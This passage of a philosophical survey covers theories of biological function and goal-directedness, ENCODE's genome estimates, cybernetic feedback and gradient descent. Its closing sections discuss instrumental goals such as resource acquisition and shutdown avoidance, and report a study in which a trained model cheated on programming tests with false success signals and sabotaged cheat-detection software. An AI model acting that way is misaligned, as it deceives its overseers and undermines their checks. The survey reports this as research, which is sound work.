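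This theory treats new traits differently from selected-effect theories. Suppose a mutation gives one animal better camouflage. Bigelow and Pargetter say that the camouflage has a function immediately, so its function can explain its later spread. On a selected-effect theory, it has no function until selection has favored it, so explaining that selection by the function would be circular. Biologists talk as if traits spread because of their functions, and Bigelow and Pargetter's theory has the advantage of allowing this.

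However, Bigelow and Pargetter admit that the term "natural habitat" becomes vague after a sudden change in the environment and is ambiguous for domestic animals. Cummins had imagined pigeons that have plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, so flying only wastes their energy. He thought we would still say their wings are for flying. But on the propensity theory, the wings lose that function once the new surroundings count as the pigeons' natural habitat.

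Heart sounds are also a problem, because they now help doctors save lives. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an automatic by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone. But this explains why the sound exists, which their theory was supposed to leave out of the definition of function.

### A flame and a donkey

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat vaporizes wax, keeps the vapor hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, argue that organisms also maintain themselves, but do so through many parts that make different contributions. A trait T of a system S has a function, on their account, if and only if

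1. T helps to maintain the organization of S,
2. that organization produces and maintains T, and
3. S produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

A flame fails the third condition, so nothing in it has a function. A heart meets all three. It keeps the body alive by pumping blood, the body builds and nourishes it, and the body also has other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. The idea resembles Kant's natural end, whose parts produce one another.

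On this theory, pumping explains why your heart is still there, without reference to your ancestors, because the heart would die without the blood it pumps. The theory also allows for malfunction, which happens when the body maintains a part that has stopped contributing. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function there because the body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues accept some odd functions as "secondary" ones, which belong to more complicated ways of staying alive. Supporting spectacles may be a secondary function of noses.

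Reproduction is the main difficulty for the view that a part's function is what it does to keep the organism alive. Some salmon die after spawning, so their sex organs do nothing to keep them alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that parent and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself, and that the function of sperm is its contribution to maintaining that system.

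Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this concedes the point to historical theories. The semen of a donkey alive today did not help to produce itself, but the semen of earlier donkeys helped to produce it. It therefore has its function because its predecessors aided reproduction, which is what a historical theory says. To avoid this conclusion, the organizational theorist would have to treat the semen of many generations as a single thing, which Artiga and Martínez call "outlandish". They also ask why a heart's function should depend on the individual donkey and the semen's on the line, since donkeys' hearts have helped to keep the line going too.

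Mossio and Saborido reply in *Functions, organization and etiology* (2016) that the larger system is not a line of descent. The circular relation they describe does not involve time. Even in one body, the heart maintains the lungs at one moment and the lungs maintain the heart at a later one. We get a circle only by treating the earlier and later heart as the same, and we can also treat similar patterns in parents and offspring as the same.

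The comparison is weak because your heart is the same organ this morning and tonight, whereas a donkey's semen is distinct from its father's, however similar their roles. So Artiga and Martínez seem right about reproductive traits. Their argument about hearts is less convincing, because a heart does help to keep itself in existence. But then the theory explains the functions of hearts and sperm in different ways, which its defenders had hoped to avoid.

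### How much of the genome has a function?

The same DNA can count as functional under one of these definitions and not under another. Genes for proteins take up less than 2% of the human genome, and many biologists had concluded that most of the rest was "junk" that does nothing for the organism. In 2003, a large project called the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, began mapping the functional parts of the genome. Its summary of the results, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012), assigned "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome", and news reports announced the end of junk DNA.

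Two years later, Rands, Meader and colleagues estimated about a tenth of that in *8.2% of the Human genome is constrained*. They compared the genomes of humans and other mammals to find stretches that had gained or lost fewer letters than expected by chance, a sign that selection has been removing the changes. The table shows what each group counted.

| Share of the genome | What the figure counts |
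|---|---|
| 80.4% | DNA with any biochemical event that ENCODE recorded, in at least one type of cell |
| 62% | DNA that cells copy into RNA |
| 8.1% | DNA to which gene-regulating proteins bind |
| 8.2% | DNA in which selection now removes changes, according to Rands and colleagues |
| 2.2% | DNA in which it has done so in both humans and mice since their lines split |

Rands and colleagues used something close to the version of the selected-effect concept that looks at recent selection. Most of ENCODE's 80% doesn't meet even Cummins's standard for function, though critics often say that ENCODE used his concept. Cummins requires an analysis of some capacity of the cell or the body and a contribution to that capacity, whereas ENCODE required only that something happen to the DNA.

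In a 2013 paper, the biologist Dan Graur and colleagues illustrated the difference between activity and function. Suppose a mutation happens to produce a short sequence that a regulatory protein recognizes. The protein binds there, but no gene is nearby and nothing follows. The sequence has an activity but does nothing for the cell. Graur and colleagues mocked the looser use of "function" by saying it would make adding 300 grams to body weight a function of the heart.

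The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle, also in 2013, accused ENCODE of mixing the two concepts of function. He asked what the same tests would find in a pufferfish, which has about an eighth of our DNA, and in a lungfish, which has many times more than we do. If the amount of active DNA grew in proportion to genome size, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the tests count a lot of activity that makes no difference to the organism than that a lungfish needs far more regulation than a person.

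Graur later argued that harmful mutations set a ceiling on the functional share. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations. Suppose 80% of the genome is functional and one mutation in ten there does harm. (The one in ten is only for illustration.) That is

70 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 5.6

new harmful mutations per child. In the simplest model, where each reduces fitness independently, average fitness settles at e^−5.6, or about 0.4% of what it would be without them. A couple would then need about 540 children for two to survive and reproduce. If only 8.2% of the genome is functional, the couple needs between three and four. With one harmful mutation in 25, the 80% figure still requires about 19 children. In 2017 Graur put the ceiling at 25% of the genome. The exact number depends on how mutations combine and how selection acts on them, but 80% is very hard to defend as a share of DNA whose sequence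 matters.

The argument has no bearing on the claim that 80% of the genome is biochemically active, which may well be true. It also leaves out DNA whose sequence doesn't matter, such as a spacer that only has to be roughly the right length. Measures of constraint can miss such DNA too, so 8.2% may be somewhat low. A 2023 comparison of 240 mammals found that at least 10.7% of the human genome is unusually conserved.

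ENCODE has since become more careful about claiming function. Several of its researchers wrote in 2014 that its maps mattered far more than any provisional estimate of how much DNA is functional. In 2020 *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* limited functional elements to DNA that specifies a molecular product or has an activity with a "mechanistic" role in regulation, which is much closer to Cummins's account. The accompanying *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes the project's nearly one million human regulatory sites, which cover 7.9% of the genome, as candidates that "may serve functional roles". That share is close to 8.2%, but the two sets need not contain the same DNA.

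More recent experiments have tested how active DNA is in a cell it did not evolve in. In 2024 Brendan Camellato and colleagues put a human gene region, with its sequence reversed, into yeast and mouse stem cells. The yeast copied it widely into RNA, but the mouse cells kept it silent. In 2025 researchers at the University of Auckland studied human cells that carry a large piece of plant DNA, and found that copying into RNA started there nearly as often as in human DNA outside the genes. The two results seem to conflict about mammals, though the plant DNA is a far larger sample than one reversed region. If the plant DNA result holds up, much of the activity that ENCODE recorded is what a human cell does to almost any DNA. As of 2026 there is no agreed figure for the functional share of the genome, and there can't be one until people agree on what counts as functional.

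### Two questions

In the 1993 paper on Wright's successors, Godfrey-Smith concluded that biologists need two concepts of function. Physiologists use causal roles to explain how a system works, while students of behavior and evolution often use selected effects to explain why a trait is there. On this pluralist view, the two theories compete only if "function" has a single meaning. Neander insisted that it does, and held that even physiologists use the selected-effect concept. Philip Kitcher tried to unify the concepts through a broad idea of design, whose source could be either a person or selection.

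Pluralism fits the practice of biologists better than Neander's view does. Someone can measure the output of a heart without asking about its evolutionary history. But pluralists have to avoid confusing the different concepts of function. ENCODE's critics objected mainly because a figure for activity seemed to support the conclusion that most of the genome is useful and little of it is junk. Even showing that a stretch of DNA has a causal role would not show that it is useful, since it can contribute to something that does the organism no good, such as the growth of a tumor.

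The two concepts are related. Griffiths suggested that a trait's selected functions are the causal roles it played in its ancestors' capacity to survive and reproduce. Cummins had already noticed that a claim about survival value depends on a causal analysis. Harvey could find out what the valves in the veins do without knowing how veins evolved, but explaining what selection favored the valves for requires first knowing what they do.

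## Goal-directed behavior and feedback

Philosophers call behavior *goal-directed* if it keeps tending toward one outcome when conditions change or something disturbs it, as when a cat stalks a mouse. A valve in a vein has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. Behavior can have both, and they can differ. Larry Wright's example is a kind of freshwater plankton that moves up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps show that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Oxygen levels normally vary with sunlight, and Wright took the function of the movement to be keeping the oxygen supply constant.

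Goals and functions call for different evidence. Someone can identify the goal by brightening the lamp without changing the oxygen and watching the plankton sink. Finding the function requires knowing how following the light has benefited plankton. Biologists now explain many such daily migrations as a way of hiding from fish that hunt by sight. If that explanation is true of Wright's plankton, he identified their goal correctly but was wrong about the function.

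### A torpedo and a clock

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to an essay that was central to founding cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to say what makes behavior purposeful without mentioning minds.

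Rosenblueth and colleagues did not think that all machines behave purposefully. A clockmaker has a purpose, but the clock's hands are not moving toward any final state. A torpedo that steers itself toward a ship does have a target, and it corrects its course by *negative feedback*, in which signals about the remaining error act to reduce that error. Rosenblueth's group proposed to use "teleology" to mean "purpose controlled by feed-back".

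Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleological behavior narrowly enough to exclude some purposeful behavior. They counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful because the snake gets its signals from the frog beforehand. They did not count it as teleological, because the strike is too fast for anything the snake sees on the way to alter it.

A thermostat is a simple example of feedback. Suppose it is set to 20°C in a room at 12°C. Every ten minutes it subtracts the thermometer's reading from the setting and supplies enough heat to halve the difference.

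| Reading | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 8 degrees | +4 degrees |
| 16°C | 4 degrees | +2 degrees |
| 18°C | 2 degrees | +1 degree |
| 19°C | 1 degree | +0.5 degrees |

The future temperature of the room doesn't cause the heating, even though we naturally say that the heater runs in order to bring the room to 20°C. Each correction depends only on the present reading and the present position of the dial. If the power fails after the second correction, the room never gets to 20°C, but the first two corrections are the same as they would have been otherwise. The dial plays the same role as the walker's desire for health, because it exists before the outcome and doesn't depend on it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the worry about backward causation was the main reason teleology had fallen into disrepute.

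Feedback can also go badly wrong. If the device corrects a fraction *k* of the error each time, then

next error = (1 − k) × present error.

With *k* = 0.5, the error halves each time. With *k* = 1.5, the device overshoots but still settles, and the errors are 8, −4, 2 and −1, where a minus sign means the room is too hot. With *k* = 2.5, the errors are 8, −12, 18 and −27, so the room swings further from 20°C each time. Any *k* above 2 has this effect if the device can cool as well as heat.

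Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in voluntary movement.

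### Persistence and plasticity

In the 1950s and early 1960s, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by the pattern of a system's behavior, whether or not the cause is feedback of this kind. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarizes the two criteria that came out of their work:

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
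- It is *persistent* if, when something within a certain range disturbs it, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

The thermostat meets both criteria. It could start from 5°C instead of 12°C and still bring the room to 20°C. If someone opens a window and the room drops from 19°C to 14°C, the error rises to 6 degrees, then shrinks to 3 and then 1.5. Nagel's example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on the current concentration.

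Neither criterion requires a designer or a history of selection, so a system that came together by accident could have a goal, and a machine's goal could differ from its maker's. Suppose a faulty thermostat with its dial at 20°C reliably brings the room to 23°C. By these criteria, its goal is 23°C. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that such theories give a defective system the wrong goal. But this seems tolerable if we separate goals from functions, as the plankton example suggests we should. The thermostat steers toward 23°C, and it is defective because its function is to keep the room at 20°C.

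### The marble in the bowl

A more serious problem is that a marble in a bowl passes both tests. It settles at the bottom from any starting point on the sides, and it rolls back if flicked away. A pendulum does much the same. Nagel recognized that, by these tests, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless.

Nagel's solution was to require that the system depend on variables that can change independently of each other. Bedau tests several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

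- If the system needs two independent variables, we can hang a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes. It now depends on both gravity and temperature.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore equilibrium, we can give the pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet underneath.
- If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.

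Nagel later proposed that a goal-directed system must itself bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If someone disconnects the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, because if someone slices the sides off the bowl, nothing brings it back.

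Bedau concludes that no such repair will work, because these theories try to define goals without mentioning value. That may be too quick, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had a condition that persistence and plasticity leave out. They required purposeful behavior to be *active*, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. The marble rolls back using only the energy from the flick, so its behavior is passive, and Bedau's pendulums are passive for the same reason. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only controls energy that comes from the air, and a vulture that soars while looking for a carcass certainly has a goal.

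### The empty mousehole

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler criticized these theories using the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse. The cat never catches anything, so there is no outcome for its behavior to reach by different routes. Its crouching is as consistent with wanting a bird as with wanting a mouse. The patient who spills the water raises a similar difficulty, since the goal of the movement is drinking, which it never achieves.

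The obvious reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, and would change direction when the mouse did. Tugby argues that this reply either has counterexamples or is trivial. A cat that has lain down by the hole for a nap might also chase a mouse that ran past, though it was not waiting for one. And a cat that *is* waiting for a mouse might flee if one came out, because the commotion would wake the dog. We could say that a waiting cat would chase the mouse as long as nothing interfered with its pursuit of its goal, but then we have used "goal", the word we were trying to define.

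Philosophers who tried to define "fragile" as "would break if dropped" had the same trouble, since a glass packed in foam is still fragile but wouldn't break. Many of them now accept that fragility is a real property of the glass that we can't reduce to statements about what would happen. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is the same kind of property.

The goal of a homing torpedo in an empty sea is easier to identify than the cat's. The torpedo's circuits turn it toward the sound of propellers, so an engineer could work out its goal by opening it up, even if it never meets a ship. Inspecting the mechanism answers Scheffler better than any pattern of behavior does, but Rosenblueth and colleagues can't give this answer under their theory as stated. They required signals from the goal, which are absent in an empty sea, and they deliberately ignored the internal structure of the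 things they studied. For a cat, we would have to know how its brain represents mice, which brings back the question of what it wants.

### A new word for purpose

Cybernetics gave biologists a respectable model of goal-directedness, and in 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomic* to describe all end-directed systems. He wanted biologists to be able to recognize that an animal's behavior has a goal without accepting what he called Aristotelian teleology, by which he meant the idea that ends are efficient causes. Dresow and Love (2023) point out in *Teleonomy* that this was not Aristotle's view.

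Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" in 1961 but complained that Pittendrigh had defined it only by what it was not. He restricted it to systems that, like his warbler, run on a program, or code of information. A young cowbird, raised in another species' nest, seeks out other cowbirds although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose follows the first moving thing it meets. Mayr explained both by inherited programs, though the goose's program does not specify what to follow.

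Mayr's restriction excludes evolution and the marble, neither of which has a program. But it also seems to exclude the governor on a steam engine, which regulates speed by the arrangement of its parts and contains no code. Dresow and Love doubt that genetic programs can still mark the boundary in biology.

Other biologists used "teleonomy" differently. George Williams applied it to the study of what traits are for. In *Chance and Necessity*, the French biochemist Jacques Monod used it for the character of living things as "objects endowed with a purpose or project", and ultimately for their transmission of the information that makes up their species. For Monod, even a bone could be teleonomic. Mayr objected that this usage made teleonomy indistinguishable from adaptation.

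According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts like Monod's use feedback to explain why an animal behaves as if it had a goal, and natural selection to explain why it has the feedback mechanism. Separating these two questions improves on treating purpose as a single mystery, but it doesn't require the word "teleonomy", since anyone could make the same distinction about "goal-directed behavior".

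Dresow and Love distinguish two meanings of "teleology". It can refer to a kind of explanation, in which something exists because of what it does, or to a phenomenon that needs explaining, such as a falcon's pursuit of its prey. The term "teleonomy" let biologists discuss the phenomenon without seeming to endorse the explanation. That was useful in the 1960s, when many of them still associated purposes with vital forces. It became less useful once philosophers had argued that selection supports a legitimate kind of explanation by purpose. The term also didn't answer the hard question of what a goal is, and without an answer nobody could say which systems are teleonomic.

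Some biologists still use the term "teleonomy". Corning (2026), in *Teleonomy and synergy*, argues that the evolved purposiveness of living things has influenced the course of evolution. Responding to Corning's earlier work, Dresow and Love argued that no Darwinian would deny that what animals do affects their survival, and that biologists can study this under plainer names such as "behavior".

### Fields

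The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea hold that a system is goal-directed when a larger field surrounding it guides its behavior without determining its every movement. In a developing embryo, for example, the level of gene expression changes gradually from one region to another, and this gradient guides the cells within it. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that breaking a system down into its mechanisms can't explain its goal-directedness unless the explanation includes the field.

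This account explains persistence and plasticity. A bacterium swimming toward food is in a region where the concentration of some chemical rises in one direction. Wherever it starts and wherever a current pushes it, it is usually still in that region, so the gradient can still guide it. The account also keeps the goal separate from the function. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can barely use as food. The gradient guides it just as well, though reaching the highest concentration does it little good.

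The empty mousehole is harder to explain, since an absent mouse has no field. McShea thinks a want is a larger structure in the brain that directs the thoughts and movements within it. That may be right, but a field in this sense is very different from a chemical gradient. According to the John Templeton Foundation's grant description, *purpose agency and field theory*, the theory still needs work on what counts as a directing field and how fields direct the things inside them.

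McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, deny that only living things and minds can be goal-directed. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that their field theory therefore counts far too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes *terminal* processes, which run toward equilibrium, from *targeted* ones, which use that tendency to stay away from it. The cooling or warming of a cup of coffee is terminal, although it looks plastic because the coffee reaches room temperature whether it starts hot or iced, and persistent because it does so again if someone reheats it. A warm-blooded animal's temperature regulation is targeted because the animal uses energy from its food to stay at about 37°C.

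García-Valdecasas suggests that field theorists could adopt this distinction, and they probably should, since it covers both the marble and the coffee. It also fits the vulture better than the requirement that an animal supply its own energy, because the vulture uses rising air to stay off the ground. But a refrigerator also uses energy to stay away from equilibrium. García-Valdecasas adds that living things generate their own sources of guidance and are directed toward themselves as well as toward outside fields. A refrigerator's cold doesn't repair its motor, whereas a bacterium uses the food it reaches to rebuild the parts it swims with.

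## Functions acquired by learning and by training

A gut bacterium inherits its way of steering toward food, but a laboratory rat learns to press a lever for food, and none of its wild ancestors saw a lever. The rat presses the lever because pressing brings food. This explanation resembles the claim that people have hearts because hearts pump blood. Selected-effect theories can account for lever pressing only if a few days of learning can create a function or if the function can be traced to the rat's ancestry.

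### The chameleon's new color

Millikan traces functions to ancestry. If chameleons change color for camouflage (they also do it to signal to each other), the function of the mechanism in their skin is to make whatever color matches the background. Millikan calls this a *relational* function. When a chameleon sits on a carpet that no chameleon has ever seen, the mechanism's function is to produce the carpet's pattern. The pattern on the skin has no ancestors, but it has a *derived* function, hiding the chameleon, which it gets from the mechanism that made it.

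Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, works through another of Millikan's examples, the dance of a honeybee that has found nectar. The bee's dancing mechanism evolved to produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, so that other bees fly there and bring back nectar. Each dance thereby has the function of producing the steps that follow it. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever danced for that spot before.

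On this account, learning gives behaviors and concepts functions in the same way. Rats evolved a mechanism that strengthens rewarded behavior, and this mechanism gives lever-pressing the function of getting food. Roloff suggests that people have a similar mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they come across, so someone who hears about democracy for the first time acquires a concept with the function of storing information about democracy.

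### Keeping one synapse and losing another

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, accepts derived functions but thinks they are a roundabout way to explain learning. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that one thing outlasts others because of something it does. Garson argues that philosophers adopted the selected-effect theory because it explains why traits exist, separates functions from lucky accidents and allows for malfunction. If retention can do all this without copying, it is arbitrary to require copying.

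Antibodies don't need the change, because the body makes a huge variety of them and multiplies the ones that fit an invading germ. But synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, don't reproduce and only grow stronger, weaken or disappear.

Garson's main example comes from experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963. Most cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. When the researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes covered for its first months, most of these cells came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the cover was removed. Disuse alone can't explain this, because covering both eyes doesn't produce the same loss. The active synapses seem to have displaced the inactive ones. According to Garson, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying signals from the open eye, because that is why they survived.

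The two theories can have different implications for addiction. Dopamine normally strengthens behavior that has led to something rewarding, but drugs such as nicotine cause its release directly. Garson and David Papineau argued in 2019 that the brain structures strengthened this way have the function of leading the person to the drug, and that Millikan's theory can't assign them this function. Roloff replies that it can assign them derived functions, because the product of an evolved mechanism keeps its function even when conditions are abnormal. These may not be the same functions, though. A craving that leads to another cigarette performs its function on Garson's theory, but it may be failing if its function derives from what reward learning evolved to secure, such as food.

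### Rocks on a beach

Garson's theory seems to imply that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting waves. Garson answered that selection takes place in a population whose members affect each other's chances, and scattered rocks don't affect each other in this way.

Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that each rock touches only its neighbors, while members of a population interact with many others. Garson's critics proposed a rockfall, and a machine that shakes rocks together until only the hard ones are left. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) points out that in a pile of three, each rock can touch both of the others.

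In 2024 Garson revised the definition to require that members of a population be of the same type and affect each other by using shared resources. Two mice that run for the same food pellet qualify. This third attempt at a definition correctly excludes rocks, which use no resources, but it may be hard to apply to the brain. Roloff asks why the population should contain only two rival synapses, when they also depend on the same nutrients as the rest of the brain. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the same-type requirement also fails.

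Garson can fairly reply that requiring copying doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, and their smoothness has no function either. Roloff also objects that retention can't spread a trait and only explains why a particular thing has lasted. That is a real difference from natural selection, but with a learned habit, we want to know why it has lasted.

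### Training in plain steps

Artificial neural networks are a harder case because people build them and gradual adjustment also shapes them. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are.

Consider a network with one weight, *w*, which it multiplies by its input. For an input of 2, the right output is 6, so the weight ought to be 3. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6). The slope shows which way to move the weight, and the training program takes a small step in that direction:

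new w = w − 0.05 × slope.

| Weight | Output | Error | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 too low | +0.8 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 too low | +0.48 |
| 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 too low | +0.288 |

This method is called *gradient descent*. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so it is the same kind of feedback as in the thermostat. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more, and its training usually goes roughly like this:

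1. The weights start at random values.
2. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word.
3. The loss is high if the actual next word had a low probability.
4. The program calculates the slope for every weight and moves each one slightly.
5. It repeats this with other passages, an enormous number of times.
6. In later *fine-tuning*, people compare the model's answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and training moves the model toward answers that this network scores highly.

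### Is training a kind of selection?

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection requires only that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the recent ones. It needs neither reproduction nor a population. He illustrates this with a single combination lock that has 23 letter wheels. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the right combination. If each wheel stayed put once it was right, it would take about ten minutes.

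Arthur excludes the rocks for a different reason. Weathering only filters a fixed collection of them. In a network, each training step uses a random sample of the data, so the weights keep varying. They change a lot when the loss is high and little when it is low, so states with low loss last longer. Small steps also keep each state close to the one before.

Arthur concedes that these changes aren't purely random, because the slope biases them toward lower loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this bias the "crucial disanalogy" with natural selection. Arthur compares training to selective breeding, but the comparison is weak because a breeder chooses among puppies whose mutations arose regardless of what the breeder wanted. In the example above, training didn't choose between bad and better weights. Training on rewards is closer to selection, because the model produces varied answers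 and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Theories of function differ on whether learning without competition creates new functions. Garson denies that new functions arise when two nerve cells strengthen their connection simply by firing together, since nothing competes. By that standard, much of gradient descent creates no functions, though he intends his theory for biology and not for artifacts. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback, alongside natural selection, as a source of functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies his view to language models. Shea's standard seems better here because the question is whether a thing's effects explain why it is there. A weight has its value because of how it affected the loss, even though it did not compete with other values.

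### Roman concrete

If training does create functions, they may not be the ones people expect. The first five steps reward predicting text, and the sixth rewards pleasing human judges. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares this to the wallpaper cleaner that became Play-Doh, an example of a thing made for one job acquiring another.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that fine-tuning on people's preferences can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world and not just words. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that fine-tuning directs those states toward what people believe. The reply seems right when people's beliefs are false, because training rewards answers that repeat a mistake the judges share.

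*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that what a system is for depends on the purposes of the people who design, deploy or use it, not on its training history. On this account, the system's parts have the function of contributing to that purpose, even if nobody knows what the parts do. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals inside it form tiny plates that resist cracking. Forming these plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them.

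The account suits engineers, who usually want to know how a part contributes to the system's job. But suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give accurate answers, and part of the network makes it flatter people because the judges in training liked flattery. Flattery doesn't help the chatbot give accurate answers, so on this account that part has no function. The training history explains why the part is there, which someone who wants to remove it needs to know.

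### What an end requires

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also treats AI systems as artifacts. A bed has no natural tendency to be slept on, and Fourie thinks AI systems likewise have only the ends that people impose through design, training and deployment. He uses this view to explain *instrumental goals*, subgoals such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown that would help with many different ends.

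Fourie explains some of the subgoals of trained systems by Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, the sense in which a saw must be made of iron if it is to cut. If training rewards long-term planning and resources are scarce where the system operates, acquiring resources can become necessary even though nobody asked for it. Other subgoals arise by accident, as when the man in Aristotle's example happens to meet his debtor. Fourie concludes that engineers cannot eliminate such goals the way they can eliminate software bugs, and that people have to manage them instead.

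That doesn't follow from hypothetical necessity, which holds only relative to a given end, environment and set of means. Suppose a system has 50 hours of computing time for a task that takes 100. It needs more time only if it must finish the whole task. It doesn't need more if its instructions are to do as much as it can in 50 hours, or if someone allots 100 hours at the start. Even when it needs more time, it could ask for it, so taking it without permission isn't necessary. Fourie himself recommends shortening the period over which systems plan, to reduce the necessity of acquiring resources and of self-preservation. If changing the end can reduce the necessity, some changes might remove it.

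A system can also need a means to its end without pursuing it. A saw must be hard to cut wood, but that requirement doesn't make any piece of metal hard. Aristotle's builder reasons from the house he wants to build to the bricks he needs, and an AI system would have to reason the same way or learn the means through training. The argument from accidents is no stronger. Nobody can foresee every accident in a complex system, including ordinary software, yet engineers fix particular software faults all the time.

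Fourie's conclusion may still be right in practice. People want general-purpose systems to carry out long tasks that the systems' makers never saw, so the makers can't check every combination of end and environment in advance. But this depends on how people use these systems, which could change.

### Wanted, rewarded and pursued

An "imposed end" could be what the makers wanted, what training rewarded or what the system actually pursues. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that shows how these can differ. The researchers gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that falsely indicated success.

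The tasks were meant to teach a model to write working programs, but the reward went to anything that appeared to pass the tests, so the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software about 12% of the time.

In another version, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same in both versions, so it can't have determined by itself what else the model would do.

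On a selected-effect theory that counts training as a form of selection, the function of the cheating is to pass tests, because that is why training reinforced it. The sabotage was a by-product of the cheating, as the heart's sound is a by-product of its pumping, so on this theory it has no function. Unlike the heart's sound, though, the sabotage looked like an attempt to achieve something.

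## Testing claims about purpose in biology and social science

A researcher who teaches a rat to press a lever knows why the habit exists, because she supplied the food that reinforced it. Nobody recorded what natural selection favored in the ancestors of gazelles, and few societies have written down what kept their customs going. So biologists and social scientists usually infer that a trait or custom exists because of a useful effect they can observe now. Explanations by purpose most often go wrong in this inference, because a thing can have useful effects that don't explain why it exists, as hearts do when their sounds help doctors.

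### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known attack on this inference is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin 1979). "Panglossian" refers to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who thought that noses were for spectacles. The paper begins with St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches. Between the arches are four tapering triangles, which the paper calls spandrels. Each has a mosaic of an evangelist at the top and, in the narrow space below, a man pouring water from a pitcher to represent a biblical river. Any dome on four arches leaves corners that the builder has to do something with, and the artists made good use of them. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the triangles were made to hold them.

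Gould and Lewontin thought that people would see this mistake at once in a church, but that biologists made it all the time with animals. They called the habit the "adaptationist programme", in which biologists break an animal into traits, explain each trait as the best design for some job, and treat any imperfection as a compromise between jobs.

A trait can be useful and still have another explanation:

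- It may be a by-product. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up off the ground, but Gould and Lewontin suspect that they shrank because of the same changes in growth that enlarged its head and hind legs.
- It may have spread by chance, especially in a small population.
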